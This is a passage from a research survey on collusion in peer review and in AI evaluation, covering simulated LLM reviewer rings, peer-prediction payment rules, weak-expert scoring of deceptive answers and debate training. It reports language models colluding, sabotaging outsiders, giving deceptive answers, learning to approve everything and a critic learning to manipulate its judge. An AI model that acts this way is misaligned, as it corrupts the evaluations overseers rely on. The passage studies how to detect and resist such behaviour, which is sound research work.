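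These conferences accept only 15–25% of papers, and acceptances count heavily towards academic jobs. Honest reviewers also often disagree. In 2014 the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, and one committee rejected almost 60% of the papers that the other accepted. One friendly reviewer can therefore decide whether a paper is accepted, and an undeserved high score doesn't look unusual.

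Littman did not name the conference, and the organisers' analysis of the ring is not public, so outsiders can't check the details. But according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’*, three conferences held in 2019 had found evidence of such practices, and many more researchers contacted Littman after his article appeared.

In an August letter, AAAI (2026), which runs one of the largest AI conferences, said it had evidence that people may still be arranging to bid for each other's papers. Its assignment software will no longer let two authors review each other's papers if both bid to do so. The software will also avoid other mutual pairings where possible, and organisers will audit the reviews from any that remain. Authors who break the rules risk bans of several years.

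Three colluders could get around a ban on two people reviewing each other's papers by reviewing in a circle, each taking the next one's paper. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) studies how to assign reviewers without creating such circles. Li and colleagues note that these assignments are hard to compute but can be found in practice. Conferences can be large, and AAAI had to match 22,495 papers with 24,854 reviewers in the first phase of its 2026 conference.

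### A simulated conference

In Li and colleagues' simulation, every agent writes and reviews papers in one research area. The standard version has 500 agents in five areas and runs for 20 rounds. Four reviewers from the same area score each paper 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, and the conference accepts the top 27%. A saboteur reports a score two steps below the honest one, so an 8 becomes a 5. A colluder gives an ally's paper a 10. Each dishonest score has a 1% chance of being audited, and an audited reviewer can't submit papers for two rounds.

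The researchers compared four rules for who may submit:

- **Fixed:** every agent may submit three papers per round.
- **Mean:** the limit ranges from one to five and rises with the agent's average past score.
- **Tail:** the limit falls as the agent receives a larger share of low scores.
- **ICLR-like:** only agents with an accepted paper may review. They may submit three papers, and everyone else may submit one. The ICLR conference has adopted a similar test for reviewers for 2027.

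In 6,660 simulated conferences, simple numerical agents chose whatever action they expected to bring them the most acceptances. When the agents made no random choices, they sabotaged 10% of the time under the Fixed rule and 61% under Mean, where a low score can also reduce the number of papers a rival may submit later. Sabotage lowered the total quality of accepted papers by 1.5% under Fixed and 13.5% under Mean. Under the ICLR-like rule, sabotage favoured agents who could review from the start. They had 0.316 papers accepted per round, compared with 0.287 for the others, while in honest conferences the two groups were almost equal.

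For every 1% of reviews that were dishonest, collusion changed 4.4% of the list of accepted papers and sabotage only 0.7%. But sabotage lowered the correlation between scores and quality by 0.20, while collusion hardly changed it. Part of that drop is an artefact, because random choices in these runs inflated the amount of sabotage.

### How bidding undoes the protection of random assignment

If a conference assigns reviewers at random, a larger pool of reviewers makes collusion harder. Suppose each paper has R reviewers from a pool of A people, and its author has m allies in the pool. The expected number of allies among the reviewers is

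E = Rm / (A − 1).

If reviewers are assigned at random and E is the expected number of friendly reviewers on a paper, the chance of getting at least one is between 1 − e^(−E) and E. In a ring of five, each author has four allies. With four reviewers per paper, the chance is about 15% in a pool of 100 people and 0.16% in a pool of 10,000.

Now suppose each ally bids for the paper, and each bid succeeds with probability π before the conference fills the remaining slots at random. The chance of a friendly reviewer is then at least

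1 − (1 − π)^m.

The allies no longer have to rely on random assignment. If one bid in ten succeeds, a member of a ring of five has at least a 34% chance of getting a friendly reviewer, whatever the size of the pool.

A friendly reviewer doesn't always change the decision. The table shows the share of a ring's papers that were accepted because of collusion, in a simulated pool of 10,000 reviewers.

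| Assignment | Ring of 5 | Ring of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.055% | 0.243% |
| 10% of allies' bids succeed | 11.2% | 42.7% |
| 30% of allies' bids succeed | 29.2% | 71.0% |

To keep the chance of a friendly reviewer below 10% for a ring of 20, allies' bids would have to succeed less than 0.55% of the time. If the conference can't tell allies from honest bidders, a rate that low would make bidding almost useless for finding interested and knowledgeable reviewers. Li and colleagues leave the value of bidding to future work. They also chose the values of π themselves, because their simulation doesn't include bids from honest reviewers.

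The 10,000 figure also overstates the protection random assignment gives when a conference is large but a paper's topic is narrow. If only 100 people can judge the paper competently, the relevant pool is 100. Ignoring each paper's highest and lowest scores is an easy extra defence, and removed 31% of a ring's advantage in pools of 50.

### Language models as reviewers

Li and colleagues also ran 90 conferences in which language models made the decisions, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in most and Qwen3.7-Flash in the rest. Each conference had 50 agents and ten rounds, and most versions with collusion had two rings of five agents. The prompt described the rules and risks and listed the scores a reviewer could report, including dishonest ones. The researchers also told ring members that they belonged to an informal alliance and, in the version that allowed both collusion and sabotage, that their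 goal was to get the alliance's papers accepted.

Ring members gave allies' papers the top score about 94% to 98% of the time on average. They also sabotaged outsiders much more often than other reviewers. The researchers tested whether this was due to the shared goal by telling some ring members to count only their own acceptances. The table shows how often reviewers took the chance to sabotage under the Fixed rule.

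| Model | Outside rings | Ring members, shared goal | Ring members, own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 12% | 75% | 39% |
| Qwen | 13% | 30% | 26% |

Ring members sabotaged less when their shared goal was removed, but still much more than agents outside the rings. Numerical agents with the same selfish goal sabotaged slightly less if they belonged to a ring. Li and colleagues conclude that membership itself makes language models hostile to outsiders, in line with earlier findings of in-group bias. The models may instead have taken the word "alliance" as a hint about what the researchers wanted. The study used only one wording, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

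It is also unclear how much harm this did. When the rules allowed sabotage, the total quality of accepted papers in DeepSeek's conferences rose by 8% under Fixed and 15% under Mean, whereas it fell with numerical agents. The rise probably came from a larger number of accepted papers rather than better selection. DeepSeek agents acting as authors sat out fewer rounds when sabotage was possible, and because the conference accepts a fixed share of submissions, more submissions meant more accepted papers.

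### From a bid to a higher score

*CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated the steps between a dishonest bid and a dishonest score. DeepSeek V4 Flash played 140 reviewers with profiles based on real researchers, and 92 of them were also authors of the 100 invented papers. Each reviewer bid on the 20 papers closest to their expertise, and each paper got three reviewers. The study compared honest conferences with otherwise identical ones in which about 20% or 50% of the authors belonged to rings of two or three. Ring members targeted only partners' papers in their own field, so their bids looked plausible.

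The software ranked reviewers for each paper by

expertise match + 2 × bid,

where the match is at most 1 and bids run from −1 to 2, apart from outright refusals. A reviewer with a match of 0.4 who makes the highest bid gets 4.4. One with a match of 0.9 who makes the next-highest bid gets only 2.9. Bids therefore count for more than expertise, although reviewers who still owe the conference reviews get priority.

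| | 20% of authors collude | 50% of authors collude |
|---|---|---|
| Ring member gets a given partner's paper | 22.7% → 64.1% | 18.3% → 62.4% |
| Targeted paper gets at least one friendly reviewer | 29.6% → 71.8% | 28.0% → 76.9% |

The first figure in each pair comes from the honest conference, where the same people sometimes got the same papers because of their expertise. Nearly two-thirds of the colluders' attempts succeeded, about twice the highest rate that Li and colleagues assumed for bids. But this conference was much smaller, used a simple assignment method, and did not ban mutual pairs.

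Colluders scored their partners' papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest reviewers of the same papers did. This raised the average score of a paper reviewed by a partner by 0.84 to 0.89 points compared with the honest conference. The scores of targeted papers that no partner was assigned to review changed by only 0.03 to 0.04 points, so nearly all of the gain depended on a partner being assigned to the paper.

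Collusion had a small effect on the conference as a whole. When half the authors colluded, the average score rose from 4.34 to 4.72, but the correlation between scores and a separate measure of quality fell only from 0.80 to 0.78. An organiser looking only at overall statistics could easily miss the collusion. The same language model played the reviewers and produced the quality measure, so the measure is not fully independent. The simulation also stopped before acceptance decisions.

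Conferences could instead look for collusion rings in the bids, as Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) examine. Zhou and colleagues tried several detectors, with poor results. One caught 16 of 18 colluders but flagged 89 reviewers in total, nearly as many as there were authors. A stricter one flagged about four reviewers, about three of them colluders. Detection is difficult because honest researchers in the same field also bid for each other's papers.

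### Prompted and unprompted collusion

In *CABAL*, Zhou and colleagues gave the colluders lists of their partners' papers and told them to bid for these and score them favourably. The results therefore show what a ring could achieve, but not whether language models would form one without being told to.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, offer a way to draw this distinction. They treat each member of a team as if it were maximising

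(1 − λ) × the team's goal + λ × a smaller group's goal.

The prompt sets one value of λ, called λ_spec, and the agent's messages and actions suggest another, λ_emp. Collusion is unprompted if λ_spec = 0 and λ_emp > 0, meaning that the prompt asks agents only to serve the team, but some serve their own group anyway.

By this definition, the collusion in *CABAL* was prompted. So was the collusion among Li and colleagues' ring members with a shared goal, even though nobody told them which scores to give. The ring members with selfish goals are a borderline case. They weren't asked to help the ring, but they were told in their prompt that they had allies and could give an ally a top score. They may also have expected allies to return the favour in later rounds. In another version, DeepSeek agents chose their own allies and gave them the promised top score in 77% to 86% of reviews, depending on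 the rules. This is closer to voluntary collusion, but the agents still got the idea from the game.

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether agents collude when nothing in the prompt suggests it. Teams had to divide up work such as software tasks, and in some runs two randomly chosen agents could also talk privately. An LLM judge rated how collusive the conversations were on a scale from 0 to 5, where 2 still means coordination that could be normal cooperation. Across 19 models, the rating rose by only 0.51 when two agents could talk privately.

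The two agents' actions gave them no reliable advantage. Their average gain over the rest of the team was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. They gained with 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected by chance, and with 15 when the prompt told them to maximise their joint reward. In a longer test, GPT-4.1-mini agents gained a significant advantage, but the researchers had picked that model because it showed a large effect in the first test. The researchers also can't tell whether secrecy mattered or whether the two agents benefited from an extra chance to talk.

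None of these experiments trained the agents. CoMAS did, and its evaluators learned to approve everything without being told to collude, because their reward depended on agreeing.

### Votes that cannot help the voter

A conference could make sure dishonest voters have nothing to gain, instead of trying to catch them. In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) studied groups that select some of their own members by vote, where each member cares only about being selected. A selection rule is impartial if no member's votes can affect that member's own chance of being selected.

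Simply counting votes is not impartial, because agents can improve their position by not voting for a close rival. Alon and colleagues prove that an impartial rule without randomness must sometimes do very badly. Suppose two agents vote for each other and the rule selects the first. If the second agent withdraws its vote, impartiality requires that it still lose, although it is now the only agent to have received a vote.

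One solution is to divide the agents into two groups at random and ignore all votes within a group. To select two winners, the rule picks the agent in each group with the most votes from the other group. In this example, six agents each vote for the two others they think are best. The random split puts A, B and C in one group and D, E and F in the other.

| Agent | Votes for | All votes received | Votes from the other group |
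|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, E | 2 | 2 |
| B | C, E | 3 | 1 |
| C | B, F | 1 | 0 |
| D | A, E | 1 | 0 |
| E | B, D | 4 | 2 |
| F | A, E | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary count would select E and B, but A could tie with B by withdrawing its vote for B. With the split, that vote doesn't count anyway, and A's vote for E affects only the contest between D, E and F. The winners are A and E, with six votes in total, compared with seven for E and B.

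Averaged over all random splits, the winners have at least a quarter as many votes as the most popular set of the same size. With a single winner, for example, one group votes and the other provides the candidates. The most popular agent is a candidate half the time, and on average half of its votes then come from the voting group. When there are many winners, dividing the agents into more groups brings the result close to an ordinary count. Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, later found a rule that raises the guarantee for a single winner to one half, the best any impartial rule can do.

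The split doesn't stop vote trading between the groups. Suppose B votes for F instead of E, and F votes for B instead of A. F now beats E by two votes to one, and B beats A by the same margin, so both colluders win. Neither could have done this alone. They can even make the deal before they know the groups, because their votes never affect their own chances. If they land in the same group, the deal fails but doesn't hurt their chances.

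A voting rule that resists even pairs of colluders can guarantee results little better than choosing winners at random. Suppose a rule picks two of six agents. When nobody has voted, at least two agents have a 40% chance or less of being picked, since otherwise the chances would add up to more than two. Suppose those two then vote for each other. If the rule makes such deals pointless, at least one of them gains nothing, so its chance is still at most 40%. Under an impartial rule, an agent's own vote doesn't affect its chance, so this agent's chance stays the same if it withdraws its vote. It is then the only agent that has received a vote, yet it wins at most 40% of the time, compared with 33% if winners were chosen at random. Alon and colleagues prove the same result for groups of any size.

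Alon and colleagues suggest using their rule for conferences. Reviewers would score only papers that aren't competing with their own, so a reviewer acting alone would gain nothing from sabotage. The rule might not stop language models like those in Li and colleagues' simulation, where ring members sabotaged outsiders more than their own interests could explain. It also gives reviewers no reason to read papers carefully, since their scores can't affect their own chances. Fischer and Klimm suggest combining impartial rules with payments for informative reports, which the next section covers.

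## Paying voters for informative votes

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to reward careful, honest voting when nobody can check the answers. Each voter's payment depends on how its votes compare with others'. For several of these rules, theorists have proved that a voter who expects the others to be honest earns most by being honest too. Two research groups have since applied peer prediction to language models and reported large gains, but neither has shown that models learn to vote honestly because the rule pays them to.

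### Paying for predictions instead of agreement

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) named the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, a draft of an article published in 2005. They wanted websites to get honest product reviews. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. A buyer who has a bad experience should still think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one. If the site paid buyers for matching each other's reports, she could expect to earn more by claiming that she was satisfied.

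Miller and colleagues base the payment on a forecast instead. The buyer only reports her experience, and the site calculates what it implies about the next report. The site puts the chance that the next report is good at 71% after a good report and 54% after a bad one. The buyer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to the next buyer's report. An unhappy buyer can expect a score of −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies. These scores are negative, but the site can add a constant to every payment without changing the incentive.

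Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning no buyer can gain by changing her own behaviour while the others stay honest. But it is also an equilibrium for every buyer to report a good experience whatever happened. Each then earns ln 0.71, or −0.34, while honest buyers average −0.63. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) recounts a 2005 proof that when two voters give yes-or-no verdicts on a single item, any rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has a higher-paying equilibrium in which votes carry no information about the item.

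### Subtracting chance agreement

Suppose half of all solutions are good, and each voter judges correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two honest voters are both right on 64% of solutions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Two voters who approve everything agree on 100%. A rule that pays for agreement therefore pays voters more if they approve everything without looking at the solutions. Comparing votes on several items avoids this problem.

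In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh published a rule that rewards voters for agreeing but subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway. Shnayder and colleagues analyse and extend it. Two voters both judge solution A, and each earns 1 if they agree. The rule also compares one voter's verdict on solution B with the other's verdict on solution C, and each voter loses 1 if those verdicts match. The voters don't know in advance which solutions will be used for which comparison.

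| The two voters | Agree on the same solution | Agree on unrelated solutions | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both approve everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One honest, one approves everything | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both report the opposite of what they think | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |

Voting honestly now earns more than approving everything. Two voters who both reverse their verdicts earn only as much as honest voters, and they would have to coordinate to do it.

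Let g be the share of solutions that are good, and let d be a voter's approval rate for good solutions minus its approval rate for bad ones. The average payment for two voters with independent errors is

2g(1 − g) × d₁ × d₂.

In the example, g is 0.5 and d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for both voters, which gives 0.18.

The rule would have given better incentives to the CoMAS evaluators that were rewarded for agreeing and learned to approve everything. Suppose one voter approves 95% of good solutions and 80% of bad ones, so its d is only 0.15. Under a plain agreement reward, its partner earns 0.875 by approving everything and about 0.55 by voting honestly. With chance agreement subtracted, the partner earns 0 by approving everything and 0.045 by voting honestly.

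But 0.045 is a quarter of what the partner would earn alongside another honest voter, and it is hard to detect among individual payments of 1, 0 and −1. If the other voter approves everything, its d is 0, and every way of voting earns 0 on average. Blanket approval is therefore still an equilibrium. It is no longer profitable, but voters already doing it gain nothing by changing on their own. Honest voting also earns less as solutions improve. If 95% of them are good, two honest voters earn only 0.034.

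Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks each voter to predict how the others will vote. An answer scores well if it is more common than the voters predicted. If 30% of voters choose the right answer but the group predicted 20%, it scores well despite being in the minority. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that this would work well in practice because asking for predictions is cumbersome and people reason badly about probabilities.

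### Agreeing on the wrong thing

The proofs assume that voters have nothing to coordinate on except their opinions of the solutions. Two voters with a private channel could break this assumption by agreeing to approve the same random half of the solutions. Their votes would then match on every shared solution but only half the time on unrelated ones, earning them 0.5, nearly three times as much as honest voters. Shnayder and colleagues show each voter the tasks in a different random order, which prevents simple schemes such as approving every other solution.

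A random order doesn't help if the signal is in the solution itself. Suppose half of the solutions are long, and length has nothing to do with quality. Two voters who share a habit of approving the long ones and rejecting the short ones also earn 0.5, even if they never agreed to vote that way.

In this example, a voter who votes by length gets no reward when paired with an honest one, so honesty is stable as long as fewer than about 26% of voters vote by length. Above that share, each honest voter would get more reward by switching to length. Training would then reinforce a preference for length, even though the rule gives no reward for blanket approval.

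Task difficulty can serve the same purpose. If a batch mixes school arithmetic with olympiad problems, voters can approve every arithmetic answer and reject every olympiad answer without checking any. The rule therefore requires comparable tasks, so that voters can tell them apart only by judging the solutions.

Shared errors cause a similar problem without any dishonesty. Suppose two copies of one model are each right 80% of the time and always make the same mistakes. Each earns 0.5 by reporting what it thinks. If one copy became perfectly accurate, its payment would fall to 0.3, because it would no longer share the other's mistakes. Peer prediction pays for information that voters share, whether or not it concerns quality.

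Shnayder and colleagues credit the point about unintended signals to a 2016 paper by Gao and others (a different group from the one that measured overoptimisation). That paper suggested checking a random fraction of votes against the truth. In the length example, suppose a checked vote earns 10 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, and the usual rule applies to the rest. When the other voters go by length, an honest voter gains 3 on each checked vote and loses 0.5 on each unchecked one, so honesty is worthwhile if more than one vote in seven is checked. This requires far fewer checks than checking every vote, but it still needs some ground truth, which peer prediction was meant to do without.

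The proofs also assume that voters care only about the payment. A conference reviewer whose own paper is competing for a place has another reason to vote a certain way. So does a language model that is rewarded both for its own solutions and for its votes on other models' solutions.

### Scores instead of yes-or-no votes

When there are more than two possible marks, rewarding exact agreement can give markers a higher reward for using a coarser scale than for marking honestly. Two markers who both think an essay is weak may give it 1 and 2 out of 5. They would agree more often if they gave a 1 whenever they thought an essay deserved a 1 or a 2. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer marks from 17 online courses, covering 104 assignment questions. The condition that makes the simple rule safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible marks and for none of the questions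 with more than three.

Their alternative, the Correlated Agreement mechanism, pays for any pair of marks that occurs together more often than by chance. If a 1 from one marker makes a 2 from the other more likely, that pair also earns a payment of 1. Honest markers are therefore paid for every positively correlated pair and no others, so merging marks cannot raise their average payment. The designer must know which pairs are correlated or estimate this from many tasks. Some other strategies may pay as much as honesty, but none pays more, and markers who ignore the essays earn nothing on average.

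### Proofs of honesty and evidence of learning

A proof that honesty is an equilibrium shows that a voter can't gain by voting dishonestly when the other voters are honest. But training starts with whatever voters the developer has, and if they vote based on length 40% of the time, they may never reach the honest equilibrium.

Experiments on people have given mixed results on how much this matters. Shnayder and colleagues cite one that found compelling evidence that people settle on uninformative votes, and another in which this did not seem to be a problem. The second offered many possible answers, which made it harder to coordinate on one. Shnayder and colleagues also mention simulations of learning agents in which honesty was much more stable under rules that made it the most profitable strategy.

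A stronger kind of proof holds even when the other voters are dishonest. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, set out to make honesty the best strategy whatever the others do. Her later paper, *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021), defines this to mean that honesty maximises a voter's expected payment whatever strategies the others use, and gives a higher expected payment than uninformative voting when the others are honest. The paper also requires participants to finish the tasks without communicating.

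### How Peer Elicitation Games work

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, adapt Kong's payment to language models. One model, the generator, answers questions, and several others judge each answer correct or incorrect. The system divides a batch of questions into two halves. For each pair of judges in each half, it counts the answers that both approve (a), that both reject (b), and that only one or only the other approves (c and e). It then calculates the determinant

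ab − ce.

A judge's payment from that pair is the determinant for one half multiplied by the determinant for the other. Its total payment is the sum of these products over all its peers.

If two judges approve everything, b, c and e are all zero, so they earn nothing. For the honest voters in the earlier example, the determinant averages 1.08 over four questions, so with eight questions in total the average payment is about 1.17. Multiplying two determinants also keeps the average payment positive when an honest judge is paired with one who reverses their verdicts, because the determinant in each half is negative on average. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, the same honest judge would lose 0.18. A single payment can still be negative, since a small batch can give one positive determinant and one negative one, so Chen and colleagues' claim that the payment is never negative is true only of its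 average.

After each round, the system multiplies the probability of each verdict by

e^(η × gradient),

and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The gradient is the rate at which the judge's expected payment rises with the probability of that verdict, and η is a learning rate, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1. Suppose a judge approves an answer with probability 60%, and the gradient for approving is higher by 5 than the gradient for rejecting. The odds of approval rise by a factor of e^0.5, or 1.65, and the probability becomes 71%. The update changes these probabilities and leaves the models' parameters alone.

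Unlike the judges, the generator is told to answer a question either correctly or incorrectly, and it earns 1 if their majority verdict matches that instruction. The honesty proof covers only the judges. When told to answer correctly, the generator still earns 1 for a wrong answer that convinces honest judges, so paying voters for honesty does not remove a solver's incentive to persuade them.

### What the theorems assume

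Chen and colleagues prove that with at least two judges and four questions, honesty is each judge's best strategy, whatever the others do. They also prove that the average reward approaches that of the best fixed policy, and that the judges' policies converge to a unique, truthful Nash equilibrium.

The learning results assume that the judges stay close to a truthful policy, within a region where the reward has a convenient shape. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from a model already fine-tuned to be truthful. Without this kind of restriction, the equilibrium could not be unique, because when all the other judges approve everything, no judge can earn more than zero. The theorem therefore guarantees that nearly honest judges become honest, but not that judges who start with a shared bias will lose it.

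The proof also assumes that judges' errors are independent once the true answer is known. Chen and colleagues justify this by noting that the models run separately, but separate models can still make the same mistakes, as the judges in Kohli's study did.

### What the judges learned

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the generator. The three judges were the same Qwen model and two DeepSeek models of about the same size. Training ran for ten rounds of updates on batches of eight questions from ARC (school science, in an easy and a hard set), MMLU (exams in many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

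| Questions | Judges' majority before updates | Best single judge before updates | Best rival method | Judges' majority after updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy | 84.2% | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC, hard | 70.7% | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 50.8% | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 9.2% | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gain over the best rival method was 3 to 11 percentage points. On the first three sets, much of this gain came from overcoming the two weaker judges, since the best judge alone already beat every rival method. GPQA questions have four options, so even the final 22.5% was below the 25% expected from guessing.

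The updates made the judges more accurate, but it's doubtful that they made them more honest as the theorems define it, which means reporting their own private judgements. On the hard ARC questions, the two DeepSeek judges rose from 57% and 60% to 86%, and the Qwen judge rose from 83% to 85%. If the DeepSeek judges' first verdicts were their private judgements, they ended up reporting something else. The natural explanation is that they moved towards their peers, who were often right. Chen and colleagues argue instead that the payment drew out knowledge the models already had. That is possible, but we can't confirm it from accuracy figures.

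The feedback may have passed information between the judges. Kong's conditions rule out communication, but here the judges revised their verdicts on the same questions ten times, and each judge's payments depended on the others' verdicts. A judge that starts out wrong can learn from these payments which verdict its peers favour.

The eight printed examples add to the doubt. In one, all three judges initially rejected the correct answer that a tree removing a gas from the air shows a living thing interacting with a nonliving one. After the updates, all three approved it. The judges had agreed with each other before the updates too, so a reward for informative agreement doesn't obviously explain the change.

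Chen and colleagues compared their system with an earlier one in which a generator and a single judge learn to agree. The two systems differ in the number of judges as well as the reward, so it is unclear how much the determinant contributed. A useful control would have given the same three judges the same updates but rewarded them simply for agreeing.

### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to reward solvers instead of voters. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without and then with another participant's answer in view. If Alice and Bob are two participants, Alice's answer scores

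ln P(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − ln P(Bob's answer).

Alice scores ln 3, or 1.10, if seeing her answer triples the probability the expert gives to Bob's, and −0.69 if it halves that probability. Her total is the sum of these scores over all participants and experts. The prompt includes both participants' answers to three earlier questions, so the expert can see how each tends to answer.

The expert never has to say which answer is right. Qiu and colleagues reason that a well-informed answer helps to predict a less informed one, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but not the reverse. They prove that if all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers relate, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and the most profitable one. If their beliefs vary, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are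 enough participants and experts. The proofs also involve paying experts for accurate probabilities, which the experiments did not do.

### Small experts and deceptive answers

In the main deception tests, the participants were copies of one model, some of them instructed to give false but highly convincing answers. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones, and compared this with how well an LLM judge did when it rated each answer from 1 to 10.

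The LLM judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participant was more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a capable expert can predict Bob's answer by solving the problem itself, so Alice's answer makes little difference. A weak expert depends on Alice's answer, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one misleads it more.

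The pattern is uneven, though. With two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one honest and one deceptive, a 0.5-billion-parameter expert scored the honest copy higher on 80% of questions. A 1.5-billion-parameter expert did so on 77%, and a 3-billion-parameter expert on only 44%, which is below chance.

Qiu and colleagues also checked that the method was not just rewarding participants for resembling an honest majority. They found similar trends with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants from three model families, and with the reading-comprehension model that Wen and colleagues had trained to win approval.

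Coordinated deception is harder to resist. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. With this smaller expert, a single participant who switched to deception was generally worse off, as the theorem predicts. The theorem doesn't cover participants who switch together.

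Honest answers can also be wrong, so Qiu and colleagues separately measured how the scores correlated with correctness. The participants in this measurement had between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
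| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, peer prediction tended to give correct answers lower scores than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are always low, but this doesn't explain a negative correlation. A developer who has a 7-billion-parameter judge for models of this size would do better to ask it directly which answers are right.

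The scores looked better when averaged over many questions. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the larger models tended to score higher across 85 subjects. The correlation between a model's average score in a subject and its accuracy there was 0.50 overall, but it was 0.80 in mathematics, about zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Averages can help a developer choose between models, but training depends on ranking individual answers to the same question.

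### Training on peer-prediction scores

For the training test, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To try to restore its accuracy, they then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The answers came from four copies of the original Llama model, one of them instructed to deceive. The only expert had 135 million parameters. Training on the peer-prediction scores recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on an LLM judge's scores, whether the judge had 135 million or 7 billion parameters.

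This is good evidence that a very weak model can supply a useful training signal without knowing the answers. It is weaker evidence for Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that the signal stays useful under optimisation. They scored a fixed set of answers before training began, so the model could not write new answers, see how they scored and exploit the expert's mistakes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models, quality fell only after the agent had moved far from its starting behaviour.

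Three of the four participants were trying to answer correctly, which also favoured honest answers. Training on their high-scoring answers may have restored the model's accuracy by teaching it to answer as it did before the deceptive fine-tuning. When Qiu and colleagues gave the same training to a Llama model without the deceptive fine-tuning, its accuracy barely changed.

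## Training with an opposing critic

Qiu and colleagues did not test their scores on a model that could search for high-scoring answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a different remedy under that kind of pressure. They trained a solver on votes from a weaker judge model and added a critic that earns more when the solver loses votes. The solver's accuracy peaked slightly higher than without a critic and then held up instead of falling. But the critic also learned to manipulate the judge, and the method worked only once the researchers limited how much the critic could write.

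### One model in two roles

The idea goes back to 2018, when Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate in front of a judge. A judge who can't solve a problem may still recognise a mistake once an opponent points it out. Many later experiments used debate only to help a judge reach a verdict. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did train the debaters, but half the time the researchers assigned them a wrong answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues let the solver choose its own answer to find out whether training would make those answers better.

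The solver and the critic are the same model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with different instructions for each role. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that does not change during training. It can solve about 66% of the problems itself. The solver starts slightly below that level and soon overtakes it. The problems resemble those of the AIME, the mathematics competition that also appeared in the TTRL experiments, and the researchers used the known answers only to measure results. Each exchange has four steps:

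1. The solver reasons in private, then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.

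If six of the eight votes favour the solver, the solver earns a reward of 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. Apart from penalties for breaking the format or the word limit, the two rewards add up to 1, as they do for the solver and evaluator in CoMAS. In a longer version, the solver also writes a rebuttal before the judge votes.

The procedure trains all the turns together by picking one at random and keeping the earlier turns fixed. It then samples several versions of the chosen turn, plays each exchange to the end and compares the rewards. Because the turn is picked at random, about half of the training goes to the solver and half to the critic.

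Kenton and colleagues compared this with two simpler set-ups. In one, the judge votes on the solution without a critique. In the other, the solver trains on the true answers, which gives a rough upper limit on how well the other set-ups can do.

### Measuring the judge

A judge's accuracy can hide how little its votes depend on whether a solution is right. Suppose 70% of solutions are right, and the judge approves 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 72.5% of the time, but they would be correct 70% of the time if it approved everything.

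Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose votes have nothing to do with the truth. Let TP be the number of right solutions the judge approves, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it approves and FN the number of right ones it rejects. Then

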